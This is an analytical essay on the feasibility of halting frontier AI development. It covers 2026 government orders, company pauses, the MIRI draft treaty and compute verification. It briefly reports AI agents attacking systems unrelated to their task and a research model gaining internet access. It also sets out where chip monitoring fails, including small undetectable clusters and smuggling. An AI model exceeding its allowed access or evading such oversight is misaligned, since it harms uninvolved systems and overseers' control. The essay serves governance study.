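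The department could act this fast because export law lets it tell a company by letter that a particular technology needs an export licence, and the requirement applies immediately. Officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein thinks this was probably the legal basis, and writes that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

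It is unclear whether export controls cover remote use of an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether a company exports anything when somebody abroad sends a question to its model and receives an answer. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software, but in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote use of controlled technology.

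The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that a trusted partner (reportedly Amazon) had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

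The government soon relented. A letter of 26 June restored access to Mythos for more than 100 U.S. institutions but did not mention Fable, according to a Semafor report quoted in Daring Fireball's *White House Grants Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Model to 100+ U.S. Institutions* (2026). Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reports that the department then lifted the controls on both models and that access began to return on 1 July.

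One government made a large company, Anthropic, withdraw its best models worldwide in an evening and kept one of them off the market for 19 days. It could do this because Anthropic runs its models on servers it controls and has too much to lose to defy an order. If Anthropic had already published the weights, the government's letter could not have taken the models out of circulation.

The order seems to have influenced OpenAI, which two weeks later limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a general launch. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had said that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing, but *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the government has created mandatory licensing in practice.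 In August, the administration finalised a "voluntary framework" for new frontier models and kept it secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank often critical of Trump, worries that a president could use such a system to punish one company and favour another. Such favouritism would also be a problem for a halt, because companies are more likely to obey a burdensome rule if they believe their competitors have to obey it too.

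### Stopping a release and stopping training

The June order concerned access to two finished models. As Anthropic described it, the order did not require the company to stop training new ones. GPT-5.6 was also finished when OpenAI delayed its release.

A developer can use a model internally without releasing it, and internal use may matter more for progress towards AGI. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance with research. A ban on releases would not stop that assistance, and the public and most regulators would no longer know what the newest models could do.

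A long ban on releases might still slow training by reducing the income that pays for it. But Anthropic's older models stayed on sale in June, and 19 days was too short to show how investors would react to an indefinite ban.

The ban on foreign employees affected work inside the company. Rozenshtein notes that controls on model weights could bar some of the researchers needed to fix a dangerous model from using it, and would make foreign experts much harder to hire. This would probably slow research, but haphazardly, since a researcher's nationality has little to do with how dangerous the research is.

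A halt to training is harder to enforce than the withdrawal of a model. Customers notice within minutes when a model disappears, but outsiders cannot see whether a training run is continuing in a data centre. A government would need inspectors in the company or some way to monitor its chips.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

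The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met a government task force. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by the end of the year each company must form a team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. There are no penalties for being late. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

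None of this stops a company from training or releasing anything, and the accord has no provision for restraining a firm that has not signed it. Its main value for a future halt is that auditors who already know a company's systems could help confirm that the company had stopped.

Congress may go further once Democrats take control of both chambers in January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders want a bill addressing public fears about AI, although the White House might resist it.

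### Pauses inside the companies

OpenAI has twice paused training for safety reasons. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

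A frontier developer can therefore stop training at short notice and resume without collapsing. But OpenAI stopped to fix particular problems, and both pauses were over in about two weeks. They are weak evidence of whether it would stop for ten years while researchers looked for a solution that might not exist.

Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to protect the weights from theft and improve alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called it "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Anthropic may lose less time than this, since its researchers can use the delay to improve their methods for the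 training run.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. This will probably delay research only slightly. If each new model made research 20% faster than the last one did (an invented figure), 14 days with the old model would produce as much as about 11.7 days with the new one, so each wait would delay research by a little over two days. The delay would be longer if a new model could do research that the old one couldn't do at all. Amodei presents the wait as a small first step, and the version he has proposed for everybody lasts 60 to 90 days.

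### What the companies have asked for

The *Pacing the Frontier* statement appeared in July. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development, because the world does not have them yet. It does not ask any company to slow down now. Its signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing these tools before the government gets involved.

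Amodei went further in September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

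1. Every frontier company gives independent evaluators nearly the same access as its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else and has begun working with such evaluators. The evaluators examine the company's training process as well as its finished models, so they could notice if it broke a promise to slow down. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

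In November he proposed five elements for US legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obey the federal law.

None of this amounts to a halt, which Amodei considers infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. All three are reasons not to want a halt, but only the first is relevant to whether one is feasible, and only if authoritarian states would refuse to join. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

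He also said he had seen little point in the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive anybody or act coherently in the world. Studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is a good argument for slowing down now rather than in 2023, but it supports a pause equally well, since researchers could study the models that exist when the pause begins.

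On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). If nobody could produce adequate safeguards, the plan would halt further advances, at least at the companies that had agreed to it. Much therefore depends on who judges the safeguards and how ability is measured. Kaplan objects that Pachocki's suggested measure, how well a model predicts text, is easy to game.

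### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to produce less usually break US antitrust law. An agreement to release AI models more slowly could look like a cartel even if everyone involved cared only about safety.

On 18 September, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement to do so. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed official guidance.

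The lawsuit may discourage companies from talking to each other even if the subscribers lose. This makes antitrust law a serious obstacle to voluntary coordination. It is a weak objection to a halt imposed by Congress, because companies that obey a law have not made an agreement with their rivals. The same is true of a company that slows down by itself.

### Commercial pressure

A company that slows down alone may lose customers, investors and staff to its rivals. Anthropic now also has public shareholders to consider. It listed its shares less than two weeks before Amodei announced the six-week delay.

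Amodei calls his answer a race to the top. Anthropic adopts a safety practice that appeals to job candidates, and he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Those companies then become more interested in it. He considers the effect powerful but admits that it works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

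Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a poor bargain because Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt better practices, and he considers even the best of those practices inadequate. Recruitment would also be a difficult way to spread a halt. Evaluators and careful testing may attract ambitious researchers, but a company that stopped building better models would have much less to offer them.

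Government limits would ease the pressure by applying to competitors too. After the June order, Anthropic lost its best models while OpenAI kept its own. Under a rule that covered both, Anthropic would have lost fewer customers and had less reason to resist. Foreign companies and smaller American ones would still be tempted to take the market the leaders had left open.

### Whether a slowdown helps China

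Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sees two ways to win the AI race and thinks that Amodei's plan would reduce American chances in both. One is to publish the open-weight model that everybody else builds on. Chinese developers already lead there, and users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. Amodei wants models to have an owner who can withdraw them if something goes wrong, which is impossible once the weights are public. The other way is to reach superintelligence first, which is less likely for a country that slows down.

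Leavy's two aims conflict, because if American companies published their best weights to win users, Chinese developers could download them and catch up. Qwen's popularity helps Chinese business and influence, but it doesn't show that China is close to superintelligence.

The worry about losing the race to China is harder to dismiss. Amodei proposes to keep restricting China's access to chips while the leading companies slow down, and he supports three bills for this purpose. Mowshowitz agrees that there are other ways to hold China back and that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Whether it is large enough depends on how many precautions the companies take. Two six-week delays would use up a three-month lead unless China also slowed down.

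The objection is strong against a halt by the United States alone, because Chinese companies could overtake American companies that had stopped advancing. It is much weaker against a joint halt. The two governments have already agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is a very modest start but suggests that Chinese participation is worth trying to negotiate. And, as in the two-developer game, winning is worth little to a country that expects the winner to lose control of its AI.

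### How much time restraint buys

The time gained depends less on how strict a rule is than on who remains outside it. Once the bound developers stop, the nearest unbound one needs a certain time to reach the frontier they left:

| Who stops | Nearest developer still working | Time until it reaches the old frontier |
|---|---|---|
| One American company | Another American company | At most a few months |
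| All American companies | A Chinese company | About 6 months (2025 estimate), or 3 to 10 on 2026 tests |
| American and Chinese companies | A company elsewhere | Perhaps a couple of years, or less with open weights |
| Everyone whom inspectors can find | A secret project | Depends on its chips |

In 2025, Scher and colleagues made the estimates of six months and a couple of years. The six-month estimate has held up well, since testers in 2026 found that the best open models, most of them Chinese, were three to ten months behind.

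If American developers stopped, the delay to AGI would depend on how fast Chinese developers progressed afterwards, as well as on how far behind they were. Suppose that at the current pace American developers are two years from AGI and Chinese developers are six months behind them. (The two-year figure is invented.) If the Chinese kept their pace, they would reach AGI in two and a half years, a delay of six months. If they progressed at half that pace without new American models and published methods to learn from, they would need five years, a delay of three years. If they sped up, for instance by hiring researchers whom American companies had dismissed, the delay would be less than six months.

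The estimate for a joint pause is harder to check because published comparisons concentrate on American and Chinese models. It looks optimistic, since a firm in a third country could start from the best open-weight Chinese model released before the pause and might match the pre-pause frontier well within two years. Reaching AGI could still take the firm much longer.

For these reasons, Scher and colleagues want an agreement that starts with the United States and China and then expands to all other countries. They expect most countries to join willingly and suggest sanctions for those that refuse.

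### What accumulates during a pause

Another objection is that a pause only stores up progress. Factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving methods, so when the pause ends, a developer can carry out a far larger and more efficient training run than anyone has before. AI capabilities then jump instead of rising gradually, which leaves less time to notice problems. People call the unused potential an overhang.

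A simple calculation shows when this matters. Suppose that the computing power available for the largest training run normally doubles every year and that methods become three times as efficient. Together they make the largest run six times as effective each year. The doubling is an invented figure, and the threefold gain is Barnett's estimate. The table shows what a two-year pause achieves if the winner of the first race afterwards can use everything that has accumulated at once:

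| During the pause | Jump at the end | Normal progress made up at once | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods improve as usual | 36-fold | 24 months | None |
| Chips as usual, methods 1.5-fold a year | 9-fold | 15 months | 9 months |
| No additional chips, methods 1.5-fold a year | 2.25-fold | 5 months | 19 months |
| No additional chips, methods 1.1-fold a year | 1.2-fold | 1 month | 23 months |

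The objection is completely right in the first case, because the pause gains nothing in the end and produces a dangerous jump, but it hardly matters in the last case. A ban on large training runs alone would probably fall near the second row, because companies would still want chips for running existing models and researchers could still do small experiments.

The table probably overstates the jump. Engineers need time to learn how to use much larger clusters, and researchers cannot fully test methods that work best at large scale while large runs are banned. Governments could also raise the limit in steps, as Altman and Brockman's proposal would allow, and examine the models at each step before permitting the next.

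A sudden jump would also be less dangerous if alignment researchers had used the pause well. Two years of work on existing models might reduce the risk more than the lost warning time increases it. Nobody can know this in advance, but the possibility is a reason to judge a pause by what people do during it as well as by its length.

If somebody breaks the pause, there are no steps, and that developer can use whatever chips and methods have accumulated.

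A halt that covered only the leading companies, and not the chips they use, would also free chips for others. OpenAI rented most of the 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents it used at the end of 2025, and if it had to stop training, the owners would look for other customers. A tenth of those chips could supply at least 200 firms with 1,000 H100-equivalents each, probably at lower prices than today's.

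## Controlling the hardware, and how small a project could be found

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI in November 2025 would cover those spare chips, because it regulates chips regardless of who owns them. Its stated aim is to prevent ASI, but it would also halt development towards AGI, because Scher and colleagues want progress to stop before an AI system can automate AI research.

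### How the agreement would work

The United States and China would lead the agreement through a joint Executive Council, with a technical body to coordinate inspections. Other countries would join later.

The central rule would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to show its code and data to the technical body and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors would allow only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

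A stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models, because nobody can take back weights once they are published. This limit would have ruled out the roughly 7×10^23 FLOP of additional training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into the May 2025 version of R1.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, whereas a developer can calculate the FLOP in advance. In its explanation of the thresholds, MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute ASI would take and that a limit of 10^24 FLOP is a gamble. It chose a figure slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. *How to Catch a GPU* compares three other proposals for international limits, which set higher ceilings of 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. The EU's AI Act treats models above 10^25 FLOP as a possible systemic risk but doesn't ban them.

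To enforce the training limits, governments would find every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a monitored site. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. Inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun declared work to check that nobody was training a new model. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

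Inspectors would also follow each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, which is feasible because so few companies make these chips. Any factory the inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and countries outside the agreement could not normally buy any.

The draft also restricts research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, improves AI chips, or helps developers train a model across scattered sites. Researchers could still build AI for particular uses, such as diagnosing diseases.

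If somebody broke the rules, member states could impose sanctions, sabotage the project through cyber operations or, as a last resort, destroy its hardware by military force. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and give up or disable its large clusters.

These provisions would be hardest to apply to the United States and China, the two leading powers. Members could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspected site, but the Executive Council would have to agree unanimously, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Both countries would still have their own intelligence agencies. The draft takes the idea of surprise inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that the convention's members have never carried one out.

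A government could also expel the inspectors and use the chips it already had. With 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed, it could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Scher and colleagues considered an agreement that would destroy existing chips, which might force a cheating country to spend a decade or more rebuilding its supply. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of current AI, and because they think inspections and the threat of force would be enough.

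### What the rules mean for small actors

The hardware rules would barely affect a person with one H100, because that chip would take more than nine months to reach even 10^22 FLOP. A group with 16 H100s could keep them unmonitored, since the rule covers only larger clusters, but would need approval for any training run longer than about 18 days. A firm with 1,000 would have to declare them and could train only under supervision.

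The 16-chip group is therefore the largest actor whose hardware the draft does not regulate. In a year it could perform about 2×10^23 FLOP, which is a fifth of the threshold for the draft's outright ban but 20 times the threshold for requiring approval. If the group went ahead without approval, inspectors might never find out. MIRI itself says a limit of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

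The threshold of 16 H100s was chosen partly to avoid bothering ordinary people, few of whom own that much hardware. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues also noted that models trained with 10^22 FLOP had so far appeared harmless, and that a run of 10^24 FLOP on 16 chips would take years.

One reader of MIRI's explanation replied that ASI might be possible with only 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in about three days. Since no government could enforce a limit that low, the reader wanted a plan that didn't depend on one. This is a fair objection to any hardware agreement, but it applies only if somebody discovers a method that needs far less computation than any known today.

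### Finding chips that nobody has declared

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks. Inspectors have to stop people from misusing chips at monitored sites, keep new chips from going anywhere else, and find existing chips that nobody has declared.

They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the compute needed for dangerous AI falls. Inspectors at a monitored site know where the chips are and can have the power cut if all else fails. They can also track new chips from a handful of factories, and governments could halt production if tracking broke down. Monitoring sites and tracking new chips become more expensive when 100 chips are as dangerous as 10,000 used to be, but not fundamentally harder. Finding undeclared chips becomes harder because a smaller site is more difficult to tell apart from other buildings, and there are many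 more buildings to check.

Investigators could start from Epoch AI's data, which traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them small companies it can identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, enough for 1,000 firms with 1,000 chips each.

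A chip's location may be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI has traced only about 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites and used only public information. Smuggled chips are even harder to trace. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Satellite images can reveal large sites without anyone's permission. In one test, a program that searches these images for data centres found every site that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute this to cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips needs machinery that is unusual for a building of its size, but one with 1,000 can use the same kind as a hotel or a supermarket.

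The number of candidate sites also grows quickly as the size threshold falls. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide probably use more than 10 megawatts. Inspecting all of them would be similar in scale to the work of the IAEA, which monitors over 700 nuclear facilities. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100s. At that scale, a search by electricity use alone would also pick up millions of ordinary businesses that use about as much.

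The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single public study whose sample included few small sites. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than that, but a determined state might be able to hide even a larger one.

Better chips would also fit more computing power under the same limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that AI chips' performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued for five years, a 10-megawatt site could hold the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s instead of 10,000. This is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research on more efficient chips.

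### Between sixteen chips and ten thousand

Koopmanschap and Barten's forum post *Is a pause enforceable?* concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. But a run needs fewer chips if the developer is willing to wait longer. A site just too small for satellites to find could perform about 1.3×10^26 FLOP in a year, 130 times the limit in the MIRI draft. A developer could reach that limit in two months with only about 500 H100s.

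Satellites alone therefore cannot enforce a ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP. The table shows how Scher and colleagues rate three of the other ways a government could find clusters within its borders, and gives their timetable for registering clusters. The times to reach 10^24 FLOP assume that clusters run at 40% of their peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Satellites and aircraft | Sales and supply records | Interviews and informants | Registered by |
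|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 4 weeks | Somewhat useful | Very useful | Very useful | Day 10 |
| 100 | 9½ months | No use | Somewhat useful | Very useful | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | No use | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Year 2 |
| 1 | 79 years | No use | No use | No use | Never |

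These ratings are judgements and not entirely consistent. Scher and colleagues call sales records only somewhat useful to a government looking for its own clusters of 16 to 100 chips, but very useful to foreign inspectors checking that government's work. The timetable also differs from the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the limit. Two years seems more realistic for the smallest clusters.

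Between 16 and 10,000 chips, enforcement depends mostly on records and human sources. Investigators can compare manufacturers' and distributors' sales records with what owners declare, and can talk to the technicians who build and maintain data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that whistleblowers and records of each chip's successive owners could be effective even if a developer split its work among relatively small clusters.

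Governments can give people strong reasons to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. People who already fear superintelligence might need less persuading.

Whistleblowers are much more likely to expose a large team than a small one. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 2% chance per year (an invented figure) of reporting it, independently of the others. The Kimi K2 paper lists 168 authors. A team of that size would have about a 3% chance of staying secret for a year, while a team of five would have a 90% chance. The large team's real chances might be better, since its leaders would choose people who shared their views, but the difference would remain large.

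Better technology could eventually help find small clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways to control AI hardware. Export controls and physical inspections are ready to use. The tools a treaty most needs are the least developed. They include meters inside chips that count operations, cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, and switches that disable a chip unless regulators renew its licence. Meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips.

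A method for checking a chip's location is closer to being ready. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Several dozen servers could cover the world, and Ansari cites an estimate that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years.

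Such a system could show that a chip had left the country where it was supposed to be, but not which building it was in. It would also be of little use for tracking existing chips at first, because their owners could refuse to install the software. For the first years of a halt, governments would have to find most small clusters without location data from the chips.

### Why the draft restricts research

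A limit of 16 H100s caps capability at a fixed level only while training methods stay the same. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, then after about two and a half years one H100 could do what 16 can do now. If it fell sixfold a year, this would take about a year and a half. Regulators would then have to monitor single chips, which Scher and colleagues say in their table could never be done.

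The technical body could lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days the change would need the Executive Council's approval, which either the United States or China could refuse. Even if both agreed, lower thresholds would mean searching for smaller clusters. It is therefore much better to prevent methods from improving than to keep lowering the thresholds in response.

Scher guesses that a ban would reduce effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most people obey the law and investors would not want to fund illegal work. He calls this figure speculative, and it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban.

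Cotra's square-root rule for research labour and experiment compute gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose compute for experiments falls to a tenth, and methods were improving threefold a year before that. The table shows how long it would then take for one H100 to match what 16 can do now.

| Research labour that remains | Years without AI help | Years if AI makes researchers ten times as productive |
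|---|---|---|
| All of it, with no cut in compute | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 25 | 8 |
| 1% | 80 | 25 |

If Scher's guess is even roughly right, research restrictions could extend a halt from a couple of years to decades, partly by making researchers work in secret. An unpublished discovery helps only the group that made it, so a hundred small groups working separately would progress more slowly than the same people sharing their results. But one anonymous leak could undo some of this slowdown.

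One objection to such a ban is that nobody can verify it. About half of the innovations Barnett studied needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small. He replies that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in larger ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier need more chips and are easier to detect. The number of people with the necessary skills is also fairly small.

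Scher lists 28 measures that might help, though some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. Known AI companies would be the easiest to supervise. Inspectors could work full time in company offices, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978, and AI systems could search company code for forbidden methods. Against a secret state programme, governments would rely on spies, interviews and whistleblowers. The list also includes lie detectors, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening people.

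The list is least useful against a few academics working alone. Scher expects them to make progress slowly, or through an entirely new approach, if they make any at all. But Byrnes worries about exactly that kind of approach, and the small team he describes might need no more chips than the draft allows it to keep. The best hope of stopping such a team is that its members obey the law, or that someone who knows them reports what they are doing.

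The ban would also burden people who obey it. The draft forbids teaching or publishing banned research, which could conflict with freedom of speech in the United States. A 1946 American law already makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. When a magazine tried to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, the government went to court to stop it. The Supreme Court might have decided whether such secrecy is constitutional, but the government dropped the case.

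Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They defend it because, if only chips were limited, research would eventually make ordinary computers dangerous, and governments would then have to choose between monitoring everyone's computer and giving up the halt. That reasoning is sound for a halt of several decades. A pause of a year or two to study current models could probably work without a broad research ban.

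### Which losses of control would be permanent

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett identifies fifteen developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI, and rates how difficult each would be to reverse:

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new approaches that need much less training compute; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of such a model; the release of AI that can survive without human help |
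| Difficult to reverse | Too many existing chips that nobody can track; chip production that nobody can track; training across scattered sites; the failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; less favourable geopolitics |
| Reversible | Ways to defeat the monitoring of chips; the political influence of AI companies; states' refusal to accept inspections; a lack of credible enforcement |

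Everything in the top row is either knowledge or software. Governments can seize chips, and a hostile state can later decide to admit inspectors, but nobody can make everyone forget a training method or prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. Barnett thinks even the spread of chips to hidden sites could be difficult, rather than impossible, to reverse.

The developments also make each other worse. A million untracked chips matter more if developers can train across many sites, and even more if each training run needs fewer chips. If someone publishes a dangerous model, small clusters become dangerous even if nobody is training anything.

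Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any model that can substantially help develop another that could cause the harm directly. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they judged that existing models were not obviously capable of giving such help, so the draft allowed people to keep running them. METR has since attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance.

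If METR is right, some existing models may already fit Barnett's definition, at least when they can use a large company's chips. A halt that began now might have to control how people use those models as well as stop the training of new ones. That would be a much bigger task, because inspectors would have to distinguish a model writing ordinary software from one improving a training method, even on small clusters.

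Barnett says there are no clear points of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training a model what it will be able to do. He concludes that governments should act early. Someone who doubts the danger could reply that the same uncertainty makes it hard to know whether any action is necessary. But most of what Barnett recommends would be useful even without a halt. Governments could track AI chips, require location checks in new ones, protect whistleblowers, and keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that would probably refuse inspections.

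He also suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power from large data centres. Of all his recommendations, this would do the most to control small actors. A university group could still run its experiments, but the chips it used would be in a building that inspectors already knew about. Small developers would, however, depend on a few cloud companies for permission to work.

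### Who would control the controllers

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard criticised proposals to license the most capable models, arguing that strict controls on AI development could be more dangerous than the AI. Under licensing, he wrote, a few companies would have full use of the most powerful technology in history while everyone else got a restricted version. People who wanted power would try to steal the models or take over the companies and agencies that controlled them, and the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world.

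Howard preferred regulating how people use AI. Governments would hold people liable for the harm they cause and require them to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He favoured open models because many more people could then study threats and build defences.

Some of his criticism does not apply to a halt. Under the MIRI draft, no company would get a licence to build superintelligence while others had to wait. But companies would keep any powerful models they had already trained but not released, so an existing advantage could last as long as the halt.

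Scher and colleagues respond to the charge that their agreement is authoritarian by comparing it with what they expect to happen without it. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, they write, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. The agreement would prevent this and give societies time to decide who should have such power. They also propose to limit abuse by giving inspectors narrow powers, requiring several countries to share control, and making the system's work transparent.

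This answer is persuasive only to someone who thinks that superintelligence might arrive fairly soon. To anyone else, a halt would certainly concentrate power in order to prevent a concentration that is only speculative. The proposed safeguards are also weak. Two governments would hold vetoes over the whole system, and the technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes it considered safe. The detailed results of that body's tests on new models would be secret by default, according to MIRI. Independent courts and a public record of every exemption would make the arrangement easier to trust.

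Howard also argued that developing a model cannot do harm, because a model has to be in use before it can affect anything. That argument is less convincing now, because OpenAI paused training in September after an incident with a research model, and companies use their models for research before releasing them. Rules that apply only to a product's users would not cover what happens inside the company.

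### Home computers

Howard also objected that limits on training would require governments to monitor personal computers, since gamers could join their machines together to train a model. He pointed out that in 2023 gaming machines had more computing power in total than machines for AI.

Koopmanschap and Barten leave home computers out of their analysis, so their conclusions apply only to specialised AI chips. The MIRI draft also covers other chips if enough of them are gathered in one place. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computer hardware, so the limit of 16 H100-equivalents corresponds to roughly 50 to 160 home computers. That limit would allow a household with several gaming computers but not a warehouse full of gaming cards.

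Home computers are hard to pool because they have small memories and slow connections, so Howard was too quick to conclude that limits on compute were already impossible to enforce. He would be right if better methods allowed someone to train a dangerous model on a single gaming computer. Scher and colleagues agree that monitoring home computers would be morally undesirable, and they doubt it would be possible. They again propose restricting the research that could make such monitoring seem necessary.

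### Political will

No government has proposed anything close to the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to accept it, and the 2026 agreements covered audits and hotlines. MIRI replies that a lack of political will is often decisive "right up until it suddenly isn't". A serious accident, a near miss or a change in public opinion might make governments willing to act quickly.

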